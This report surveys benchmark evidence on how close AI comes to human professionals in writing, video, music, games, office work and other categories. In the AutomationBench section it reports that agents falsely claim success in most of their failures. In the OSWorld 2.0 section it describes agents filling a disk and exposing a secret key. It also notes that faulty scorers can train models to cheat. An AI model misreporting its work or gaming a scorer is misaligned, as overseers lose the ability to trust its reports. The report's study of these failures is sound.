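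*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes three marketing campaigns that tested AI-refined messages against human ones on real customers. Two of the campaigns reached more than two million people each. In each campaign, the best AI-refined message did 36% to 47% better than the best human one. But AI had more entries than humans did, with 10 against 3 in one campaign and 25 against 7 in another. Even if the AI and human messages had come from the same range of quality, an AI message would have come first more than three-quarters of the time in either of those campaigns. The results are good evidence that AI helps a company find a better message, since extra versions cost little, but weaker evidence that AI writes better than a copywriter.

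It is unclear how much readers mind knowing that AI wrote something. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in the ratings that about 250 people gave to short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or not labelled, though a sample of that size could easily miss a small drop in ratings. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports instead that people enjoy identical writing less if they think AI helped produce it.

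Some people clearly want AI fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that more than a third of the chatbot conversations studied included fiction, counting roleplay, fan fiction and erotica. Much of this would never have been a job for a professional writer, so the finding doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone.

### Images and video

A picture can look good and still be unusable, so the most relevant evidence on images comes from the design jobs in the Remote Labor Index and in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work. Even simple pictures need checking. In *Co-Director*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) used AI to make logos and product pictures for fictional brands, and had to regenerate 15% of them after checking them by hand.

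Short AI videos often pass for real footage. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people watched 18 real clips and 18 AI clips of historical scenes, film and media content, and nature. They judged clips that AI had made from a written description to be real 57% of the time, compared with 64% for real footage. They were much better at spotting clips in which AI had animated a still image, identifying them 79% of the time. There were only six clips of each kind, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed the result. The study also measured only whether the clips looked real, not whether they were interesting to watch.

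AI-generated video clips have become longer. *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (Kobsik, 2026) reports that the model can make 30 seconds of video at once and extend the result several times, while Google's Gemini Omni Flash stops at about 10 seconds. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says users can make videos several minutes long by extending clips this way.

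The hardest part of making a longer video is keeping people and things looking the same throughout. A video model can take only a limited amount of earlier footage into account, and small errors build up. *SlotMem* (2026) explains that characters are especially likely to change when they return after a long gap. *GroundShot* (2026) tests other likely triggers, including changes of viewpoint, crowds and characters who look alike.

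Some systems keep characters consistent between shots much better than others. *PersonaShot* (2026) compared nine systems on short scenes with several shots. An earlier version of Seedance or a similar model kept the characters recognisable, while one weaker system replaced a character with a vase. Picture quality is less of a problem. In the minutes-long stories that *Agentic LongLive* (2026) tested, quality fell only slightly between the first minute and the last.

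### Music

Listeners find it very hard to tell AI songs from human ones. Deezer (2025), a French music streaming service, commissioned a survey from the polling company Ipsos in which 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human song and said which were fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97% failed.

That number exaggerates how badly listeners judge songs, because anyone who misjudged even one of the three songs counted as failing. People who guessed at random on each song would fail 87.5% of the time. Fewer people passed than would have by guessing, so at least one of the songs probably misled most listeners. Three songs are too few to show how often people misjudge AI music in general.

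Other tests used more songs. In *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners heard pairs of songs and chose the more realistic one, and several AI models ranked above the human recordings. The listeners judged realism rather than quality, and a polished AI song could beat a rough human recording. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues found that listeners identify AI songs more reliably when the two songs in a pair are similar. A test that pairs an AI pop song with a human jazz recording may therefore make AI look more convincing than it is.

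### Does anyone listen to it?

By October 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and they made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, meaning someone faked plays to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could make up as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

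Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, so many listeners would never come across one, however good it was. Deezer gives this as the reason for their low share of streams. The comparison is also uneven because total streams include decades of older music, while AI tracks are nearly all new. Most songs that people upload probably get very few plays too.

Evidence from other services suggests that people listen to more AI music when nobody filters it out. According to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter*, Deezer looked at more than 53,000 subscribers who had joined from other services in October and found that 57% already had at least one AI track in their library. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none in their playlists. On Spotify, AI bands that don't tell listeners how they make their music get millions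 of streams, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026).

However, having one AI track in a library is weak evidence that a listener seeks out AI music, because they may have saved it by accident. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says people replay AI songs they like just as they would any other song but become much less attached to the artists. That could greatly affect concerts and merchandise. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also describes a survey in which interest in AI music fell over time, although about a third of people were indifferent.

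Deezer's figures are therefore good evidence that most AI uploads have no audience, but we can infer little from them about the quality of the best ones. A better test of quality would be to recommend new AI and human songs equally often, without labels, and count how many people saved each song and came back to it a month later.

### Games

AI agents can build small games that work, but there is much less evidence that people want to play them. Most tests compare AI agents with each other, not with professional game developers.

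*GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) had an AI judge play 200 browser games and check whether each had the features specified in its instructions. The judge agreed with people on 87.9% of the checks, nearly as often as people agreed with each other. Such a judge can find faults like a broken door or a missing score, but these checks don't measure whether the game is fun.

*PlayCraft* (2026) tries to make games more engaging by having one agent play them and another revise the code. A game worth replaying should reward practice, so the researchers measured how much the playing agent improved. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that this improvement rose from 12.4 to 34.3 points at the highest skill setting, but nobody has tested whether people find those games more engaging. The same survey describes a study of another system, in which 14 people agreed with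 the AI's ranking on two of three pairs of games and reversed it on the third.

Professional developers also spend much of their time changing games that already exist. *GameAnything* (2026) tests whether agents can add new material to 14 existing games without breaking the rest of the game. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 24.9 points on the construction score, so the choice of model still makes a large difference.

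### Why a commission is harder than a clip

Someone who posts AI clips online can make twenty and keep the best one, even if it isn't what they had planned, but a professional has to make what the client asked for. The client may want a particular kettle, a particular actor and a price that appears on screen for three seconds, and can't use a video of a different kettle, however beautiful it is.

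The client will probably also want changes. If the price goes up, an editor with the project files can replace the text without changing anything else. A video generator may have to regenerate the shot, and the new version could have a different kitchen. Newer tools reduce this problem. Seedance 2.5, for example, lets users change what happens at a chosen moment.

An agent can also write a video as code. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes people using Claude Opus 5.5 to produce promotional videos, one for about $2. Changing a colour or a caption means editing a few lines of code, and the rest of the video stays the same. This works well for charts, captions and moving graphics, but it doesn't produce convincing footage of an actor drinking tea.

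These demands help explain why AI can do well in blind tests but fail most of the mixed freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which include animation and design.

### Making a one-minute advertisement

Two experimental systems show how an agent can go from a brief to a finished advertisement. One is Co-Director, from Google. The other is AdProducer, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdProducer*, built at the University of Central Florida. Their advertisements last only 12 and 10 seconds, but an agent making a one-minute version could follow much the same steps:

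1. **Read the brief.** The agent works out the product, the audience and what the advertisement must include. If the brief is vague, it has to ask the client or guess.
2. **Research the product.** It searches for facts and official pictures. It may find last year's model, or a version in the wrong colour.
3. **Write the story and storyboard.** The storyboard gives the action, camera movement, timing and on-screen text for each shot. A false claim here will reach the finished video unless something catches it later.
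4. **Draw the first frame of each shot.** The agent compares these frames with each other and redoes any in which the actor or product looks different. When Song and colleagues removed this check, the score for showing the product and logo correctly fell from 79.8 to 70.0 out of 100.
5. **Generate the clips.** The video model animates each frame. The product can still change shape as it moves, and the text can turn into nonsense.
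6. **Add sound and edit.** The agent makes a voiceover and music, then joins everything together. The narrator may describe a feature after it has left the screen.
7. **Check and revise.** The agent looks for mistakes, and then the client asks for changes. Neither experiment included a client who did this.

Research makes a large difference. An ordinary video generator given only the brief scored 3.5 out of 100 for showing the right product and 1.3 for correct text. With AdProducer's research and storyboards, the same generator scored 36.5 and 40.4. Research was especially valuable because many of the products had come out too recently for the models to know about them.

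An AI judge gave those scores, and human viewers gave higher ones. In a test with 15 people and eight briefs, AdProducer averaged 4.75 out of 5 for showing the product faithfully. The viewers had only one official picture to compare with the video, so they may have missed errors that a manufacturer would notice. The results show that these systems beat simpler AI, but neither study compared its advertisements with ones from a human agency, so it is unclear whether they match professionals.

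A one-minute video would be considerably harder. At three seconds a shot, it would need 20 shots, while Co-Director made four. If each shot has a 95% chance of being acceptable and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are is about 36%. The agent can redo a bad shot only if it detects it, and on visual quality, Co-Director's AI judge agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

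### The average professional or the best?

AI may already match an average professional at producing some short content, such as a page of prose or a marketing message. The fiction study supports this fairly well, because its human writers were probably better than average. Several had won prestigious fellowships or signed with major publishers.

The study doesn't show that AI has matched the best writers. The AI competed with promising writers imitating Han Kang, not with Han Kang herself. A 450-word passage is also too short to include much of what makes a novel great, such as an early event that becomes important 300 pages later. The researchers estimated that AI could produce the raw text of a novel for about $81, compared with $25,000 at the human writers' rates, but people would still have to turn that text into a book.

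Impressive AI films are weak evidence too of what AI can make on its own, because talented people usually direct them. Neill Blomkamp, who directed *District 9*, used Seedance 2.0 to make a 13-minute film entirely from AI footage. A 200-person creative team supported Google DeepMind's film projects with the director Darren Aronofsky. Films made by skilled directors using AI don't show how good a film AI would make from a one-line request.

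AI's work is also less varied than people's, which comparing single pieces cannot reveal. *StoryScope* (2026) gave five models 10,272 prompts for which people had already written stories. The models' stories resembled each other in plot and other narrative choices, while the human stories were more unusual on average. Software could still tell AI stories from human ones after the researchers edited out differences in style. Fine-tuning can make AI prose sound like a particular author, but that alone may not make the plots more original.

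The comparison is a little unfair to AI if thousands of people wrote the human stories, since one person might also become repetitive after 10,000 prompts. But even models from different developers produced similar stories, and a handful of models may end up writing for millions of customers.

Similarity between AI-made works matters more for some jobs than for others. A bakery that needs one poster loses nothing if a bakery in another town has a similar one. A publisher choosing 50 novels a year, or a brand that needs to stand out from competitors using the same model, has more reason to pay for a person with unusual ideas. Tests for those jobs should therefore judge a whole collection of work, with equal numbers of pieces from AI and from people.

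## How far has AI come in the remaining office work?

AI can now do most of the steps in a long office task, but it often gets at least one of them wrong. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, earned 78% of the available credit on a test of long computer tasks but completed only 42% of the tasks in full. Good tests exist for operating software, analysing data and handling administration, but there is much less evidence about how well AI can run a project over weeks.

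### How an agent operates a screen

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim on a company website. If it uses the computer as a person does, it repeats a short cycle:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, along with the instructions and a record of earlier steps.
2. The model works out what is on the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing an amount or scrolling down.
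3. The scaffold carries out the action and waits a few seconds for the page to respond.
4. The scaffold takes another screenshot, and the model checks whether the action worked. If a pop-up has covered the form, the model has to notice and close it.

Some agents take several actions before checking the screen again. This is faster, but if something moves after the first click, later clicks may land in the wrong place. In tests reported in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 still completed more tasks when it could group its actions (18.2%) than when it could not (13.9%).

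An agent can also avoid the screen by writing code or editing files directly. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort this way, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the screen. The choice of method may affect results, since GPT-5.5 did worse when important instructions appeared only on the screen.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.1

The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, from XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. The first version, released in April 2024, had 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. A program checked the result of each task. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model about 12%.

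XLANG Lab released a repaired version of OSWorld in July 2025, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5% on it, which is above the human score. However, people earned that score on the original tasks, whose faults may have lowered it.

The tasks were also very short. OSWorld 2.0, released in 2026, is a different and much harder test:

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
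|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Median human time | About 2 minutes | About 1.6 hours |
| Average steps for an agent | About 30 | More than 250 |
| Applications or services per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Scoring | Pass or fail | About 27 checkpoints per task, with scores for full completion and partial credit |
| Changes during the task | No | New messages arrive in some tasks |
| Questions to the user | No | A simulated user can answer them in some tasks |

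In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, and look up the employee's details in an old report. A new email can change what the agent should claim, and it must ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the form.

Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the new tasks, though it earned 54.8% of the partial credit. It could operate the software well enough. Agents more often failed because they forgot a requirement, missed a message that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

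Models did worse on longer tasks, and none of those compared by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The Remote Labor Index showed no such decline, perhaps because many of its long projects need a lot of production work but less tracking of scattered details.

Scores have risen quickly since then, but the test has changed too. Snorkel AI's copy of the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% for full completion. According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic reported 39.6% for the same model on task files that XLANG Lab revised in August. The two results for one model differ by almost five points, so small differences between scores from different versions mean little.

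Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, the latest version of the benchmark. This probably includes partial credit, because Fable 5.1 had scored 77.9% with partial credit and fully completed 41.7% of tasks on the August files two months earlier. A rise to 89.3% from 77.9% is plausible, but a rise from 41.7% would be enormous. Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the credit on average for tasks it didn't complete. Such work might save a person time, but someone would have to find out what was missing.

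Neither of the newer versions has a human score like the original's 72%. Two people completed each OSWorld 2.0 task while checking it, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an ordinary office worker would get every checkpoint right on the first attempt. Many would probably miss something in a task with 27 checkpoints.

AI is already faster than people. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the median human time. Cost was a larger obstacle in June, when Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. Newer models complete more tasks, so each success may now cost much less.

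### Spreadsheets and analysis

A data analyst has to choose which figures to use as well as do the arithmetic. AA-AnalystAgent, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 80 questions based on real spreadsheets and documents. In one, the agent has to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

The pass rule is unusually strict. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) explains that each model attempts every question five times and gets credit only if all five answers are correct. If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, a person still has to check its answer, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent.

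On Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5 led in August with 54%. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62.5%, or 50 of the 80 questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also very consistent. No model averaged more than 71.3% correct. A model with a 71.3% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would get all five attempts at a question right only about 18% of the time. To be as consistent as it is, GPT-6.2 Astra must be almost certain to get some questions right and likely to fail others.

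Less consistent models can look better when a question counts as answered if any one of several attempts is correct. Inkling 2 Mini scored highest on this measure, answering 91.3% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts. But an analyst who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell which attempt was right.

The most common mistake was settling on a wrong interpretation early and sticking to it. This happened in 57% of the 1,567 failures that Artificial Analysis classified in August. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but the test has no human baseline to show how often.

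### Administration across several applications

AutomationBench tests AI agents on routine work in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources. Zapier, a company that connects business software, built it with simulated versions of 47 applications. The agents send commands directly to the applications instead of clicking on a screen.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example in which the agent must record a sale to Meridian Corp and tell the right team. Two other customers have almost the same name. A spreadsheet contains both old and new exchange rates, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email that the instructions don't mention. The customer's parent company also has an urgent support case, so a second team needs to know.

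To pass, the agent has to update the right record, send both emails with the correct details, and avoid sending the announcement to three other teams. It gets no partial credit. A program checks the final state of the applications, not the agent's report of what it did.

The best overall score on Zapier's test is about 54%, up from less than 10% when the test came out. The best score is 68% in both marketing and operations, but only 46% in support and 43% in human resources.

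Artificial Analysis runs a version with partial credit, *AutomationBench-AA*, which produces much higher scores. Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives, but penalties for breaking rules lowered its score to 79.3%. An agent can therefore do nearly everything required and still do something it shouldn't, such as emailing the wrong customer.

Agents also often report success when they have failed. In one analysis of older models, Zapier found such false reports in 72% of an Opus model's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of a Gemini model's. If an agent says it couldn't find an exchange rate, a manager can deal with the problem, but if it falsely reports success, the manager might not find out until a customer complains.

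### Documents and professional work

GDPval covers a much wider range of jobs. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced it with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. The tasks require finished work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. One task, for an audio technician, is to draw a stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor.

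In GDPval, an expert in the occupation ranks the AI's work against a professional's without knowing which is which. Epoch AI explains that the result is a win, a tie or a loss for the AI. Unlike the tests of screen use, analysis and administration, GDPval therefore compares AI work directly with human work.

Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals. Once AI wins about as often as it loses, the test becomes less useful for measuring how far AI still has to go. It also doesn't show how serious the losses are. An accountant whose reports are usually slightly better than a colleague's may still be a worse employee if the others contain expensive errors.

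OpenAI has since made GDPval v2, which uses longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this test than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can't check the result because the test is internal, and a gain over an older model doesn't show how AI compares with professionals.

GDPval-AA v2.1 is a separate test that Artificial Analysis runs on 220 tasks from the original GDPval. Judges compare models' work in pairs, and the results determine each model's rating. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 in late November, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were within 10 points, less than the 26-point margin of error given in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The ratings only compare models with each other, so even a very high rating doesn't mean that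 a model has matched people.

Agents' Last Exam tests AI agents on professional tasks with many steps. The agents can write code, search the web, edit files or use graphical software, which is the main tool in about a third of the public tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher, or about 64.5% if both results use the same scoring.

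OpenAI says this score was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2's, at about 5% of the cost. The comparison isn't exact. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the score includes partial credit and covers all 122 tasks for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2. The leaderboard excluded the other nine because a different model had replaced Fable on them.

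Partial credit can also hide complete failure on the hardest work. In June, Claude Fable 5 passed none of the tasks in the exam's hardest group, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*. Newer models may do better, but their average scores don't show whether they do.

### Can benchmarks show when AI will take a job?

Epoch AI argued in a February article that benchmarks like GDPval are a poor guide to real work. AI had matched professionals on GDPval, but its effects on the economy remained small. Epoch AI's explanation is that researchers need tests they can run quickly and regularly, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, while real work is often messy and badly defined.

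The article's alternative is regular trials of AI on people's own work, and its author began with three tasks from Epoch. For each, the author forecast when AI would produce something good enough to use:

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an interactive website for a complex economic model | The site worked, but its predictions were wrong and features were missing | 10% | Late 2027 |
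| Analyse survey results and write an article about them | So many small errors that rewriting it was easier | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The AI copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The third task is the most surprising because a person would find it tedious but not difficult, and would take about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. The article cites a finding that time horizons for visual computer work were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, though they were growing about as fast. At that ratio, a five-hour horizon in programming would correspond to about three to eight minutes of visual work.

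These forecasts may already be too cautious. For the website, the author expected AI to handle software tasks about a day long by the end of 2026, but METR's November results suggest about a week. AI has also become much better at using a screen. But Epoch's later trial on its own staff's work found that no model met the standard it expects of an employee, which supports the view that benchmark scores overstate how useful models are.

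The strongest point in favour of *GDPval* (2025) is that companies can take years to change how they work, even when a technology is ready, so small economic effects don't prove the test wrong. *GDPval* argues that adoption and growth data therefore show AI's effects late, while a direct test of ability can give an earlier warning. Even an accurate benchmark of what AI can do could be a bad guide to when employers will use it.

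Epoch's criticism that the tasks are too tidy is more convincing. GDPval's tasks specify what the finished work should be and include the necessary files. A financial analyst may spend much of a week finding out what a manager wants and which figures colleagues trust, and GDPval doesn't test that work.

The alternative is also limited, because the author tried only three tasks, chose ones likely to be hard for AI, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. Another person might get better results from the same model or accept a rougher article. GDPval is much better for comparing models because it uses blind judging and covers 44 occupations. Repeated trials by workers are better for finding what prevents AI from doing a particular job.

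Even with a good set of trials, it's hard to predict when the job itself will disappear. In the source's example of preparing for a podcast, if AI could write better questions in advance, the interviewer's most valuable skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. People may not know which skills will matter next until AI has taken over the current ones.

### What the tests hardly touch

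A new employee usually becomes more useful after a few months because they learn whom to ask, which records are out of date and what the manager dislikes. None of these AI tests lasts that long. METR's comparison gives some idea of how much this knowledge matters in programming, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as experienced maintainers.

Epoch's article-writing trial gives a little evidence about how well AI learns from feedback. The author gave Claude Opus 4.5 about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but introduced new ones, and the writing still didn't suit the author. The model is now old, and two rounds are much less than months of working together. A better test would compare an agent's work in its first week with its work six months later, and do the same for a person hired on the same day.

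Managing a project over weeks is even harder to test. OSWorld 2.0's median task takes a person less than two hours, and the Remote Labor Index excludes project management. GDPval v2 uses material from long projects, but running a project involves more than producing its documents. The manager also has to notice that a supplier has stopped replying, decide whether the delay matters, and persuade someone to help.

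OSWorld 2.0 provides a little evidence on whether AI agents notice problems. Ten of its tasks change while the agent is working, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each earned less than half the credit on them. In another task, an agent saw that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed but also exposed a secret key stored in it. Someone had given the agents a job in all these cases, so the tests don't show whether an AI would notice work that needed doing without being asked.

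Taking responsibility for work is only partly a matter of ability. Like an employee, an AI can explain and fix its mistakes, but it can't lose its job or pay damages, so the company that uses it usually has to answer for them. During Epoch's publishing trial, ChatGPT's cursor hovered over a button that could have sent an article with invented footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. The author would have had to apologise. Companies may therefore keep paying people to check and approve work that AI can do just as well.

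## Which categories are likely to be matched first?

AI will probably match people at programming first and at robot control last. The order of the other three is much less certain, partly because each mixes easy work with hard work.

Five features of a category help explain how early AI masters it:

1. A computer can check the results, so a model can learn by trial and error.
2. There are many examples to learn from.
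3. The work can wait while the AI thinks.
4. It involves no other people and no physical objects, both of which can react in unexpected ways.
5. It requires little local knowledge, such as what a client said over lunch last week.

Grid Robotics' *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) explains the success of AI agents in software in much the same way, and argues that robots lack these advantages. Robots have far less training data, for example. OpenAI trained its early Codex model on code from 54 million public repositories. DROID, a large collection of robot movements, contains about 350 hours of recordings, which took 50 people a year to make.

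AI can fail at even very short tasks when they depend on local knowledge. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when AI could do software tasks that took an hour. Ho looked through a year of messages and found that a good reply usually depended on earlier conversations or on Ho's own preferences. To automate email fully, people might have to record their in-person conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

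### Why easy checking helps twice

In trial-and-error training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind the best attempts more likely. This works badly if scoring is slow or expensive, and a faulty scorer can train the model to cheat. According to Wei's "verifier's rule" from 2025, the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

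Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that checking helps again when the AI does the job. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.) An agent building a large program can work like this:

1. It writes tests for what the program should do.
2. It writes a first version and runs the tests.
3. It fixes whatever failed and runs them again, for days if necessary.
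4. Other agents add tests, in case the first set missed something.

A bad decision then costs time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it.

Greenblatt estimated in March 2026 that public models had a 50% time horizon somewhere between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, though Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

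The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's own trials. Two of them were software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research problem that experts had worked on heavily, it made only about a week's progress because it was bad at choosing ideas. Greenblatt did not name the projects, so nobody else can judge how hard they were.

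Greenblatt divides tasks into three groups: those the AI can check for itself as it works, those that only its developers can readily check, and those that are hard for anyone to check. AI is much further ahead on the first group than on the other two, which are closer together. In negotiation, a developer can score a practice deal in dollars, but an agent making a real deal can't try an offer, see it fail and take it back.

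Time horizons also vary widely within programming. Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on ordinary jobs inside AI companies is a third to a half of the horizon on METR's tasks. If both estimates are right, the horizon on software work that is easiest to check is 40 to 60 times the horizon on everyday work at an AI company.

Greenblatt also thinks that AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent. If so, AI will take longer to match people at the parts of any category that depend on judgement, such as deciding which program to build or which story to tell.

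### Scoring the six categories

The table scores each category on the five features. A score of 2 means the feature applies to most of the category, 1 means it applies to some of it, and 0 means it applies to little of it. The scores are rough judgements.

| Category | Easy to check | Many examples | Can wait | No people or objects | Little local knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
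| Content creation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Remaining office work | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Negotiation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Live calls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot control | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Programming loses a point because people who maintain software need to know its history. Content creation gets no points for checking because no program can reliably measure whether a story is good. Robot control gets one point because a simulator can check the result, although in a real warehouse a person has to inspect it.

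The totals give every feature equal weight, which is hard to justify, and they hide large differences within a category. Negotiation scores only 3 overall, but bargaining by email from a full briefing would score 6, because replies can wait and the briefing supplies the local knowledge. AI has also done best against people in this kind of negotiation. Similarly, AI has matched recruiters at conducting job interviews with a set list of topics, which need much less local knowledge than a team meeting.

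People proposed these explanations when it was already clear that AI was good at programming and struggled to control robots. Programming's high score is therefore weak evidence for the explanations. Comparisons between other kinds of work are a better test.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared AI progress on nine benchmarks. METR combined published AI scores with measured or estimated human times, running almost no new experiments, and fitted the same kind of curve it had used for its software tasks. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it did in software.

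| Work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | – |

In the long run, doubling time matters more than starting point. With a doubling every four months, AI can close a 100-fold gap in a little over two years. Over five years, that rate gives a roughly 33,000-fold increase, while a doubling every 20 months gives an eightfold one.

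The slow progress in driving fits the list of five features, since a car has to react immediately to people and objects. But this is one example from one company, and driving also requires much higher reliability than most computer work.

Screen operation is harder to explain. Its benchmark tasks don't require real-time responses, involve nobody else and can be checked automatically, yet AI was far behind. One possible reason, not on the list, is that a model reads and writes code directly but has to interpret a screen from pixels and aim a mouse. The OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. METR doubted that this fully explained the poor results, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the underlying structure of the page.

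Time horizons didn't work for video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model could do 17 hours of work. A question about a long film may depend on one scene, so a longer film isn't necessarily a harder task. METR therefore gives no horizon if, for most models, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

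*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) warns that in robotics, the time a task takes a human may not be the best measure of its difficulty. Threading a needle takes a person seconds, but it may be much harder for a robot than driving around a building for ten minutes.

METR's comparison is well over a year old, and it had gaps from the start. Benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so the sample left out most work that is hard to check. It also included few kinds of work at which AI was far behind, so METR couldn't tell whether AI would catch up at such work or stall.

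### Has screen operation caught up?

AI has caught up with people on short screen tasks. The best AI score on the original OSWorld was about 42% in spring 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 has since scored higher on the repaired version than people did on the original.

On long tasks, the gap is smaller but still large. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completes 55% of OSWorld 2.1's tasks in full, and that its 89% score includes partial credit. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If tasks in version 2.1 are about as long, the 50% horizon for screen operation is now very roughly two hours:

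| | Early 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 100 minutes | About 40 hours |
| Screen operation | About 2 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Software's lead | 50 times | 20 times |

GPT-5 reached a two-hour horizon in software in August 2025, so on these figures screen operation is about 15 months behind software. METR had estimated a lag of about two years.

These figures come from different tests with different scoring, and they may overstate progress in screen operation. Many agents now write code instead of clicking, so some of the gain reflects programming skill. But OSWorld's strict scoring counts a task with one missed detail as a complete failure, which makes the horizon look shorter.

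The main obstacle in screen work is now keeping track of a long task, rather than clicking accurately. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that tasks people consider easy are often hard for agents, so progress on longer software tasks carries over only partly to screen work.

### Work that can't wait

AI seems to improve more slowly when it has to answer immediately. *Think Fast* (2026) found that time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the kind of task. METR's software horizons, for models that can reason at length, have recently doubled about every four months, so progress without written reasoning is perhaps a third to a half as fast.

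The estimates are noisy and come mainly from written questions, not conversations. Voice systems can also avoid some of the problem by passing hard questions to a slower model. The difference is still a good reason to expect live calls to lag behind written work.

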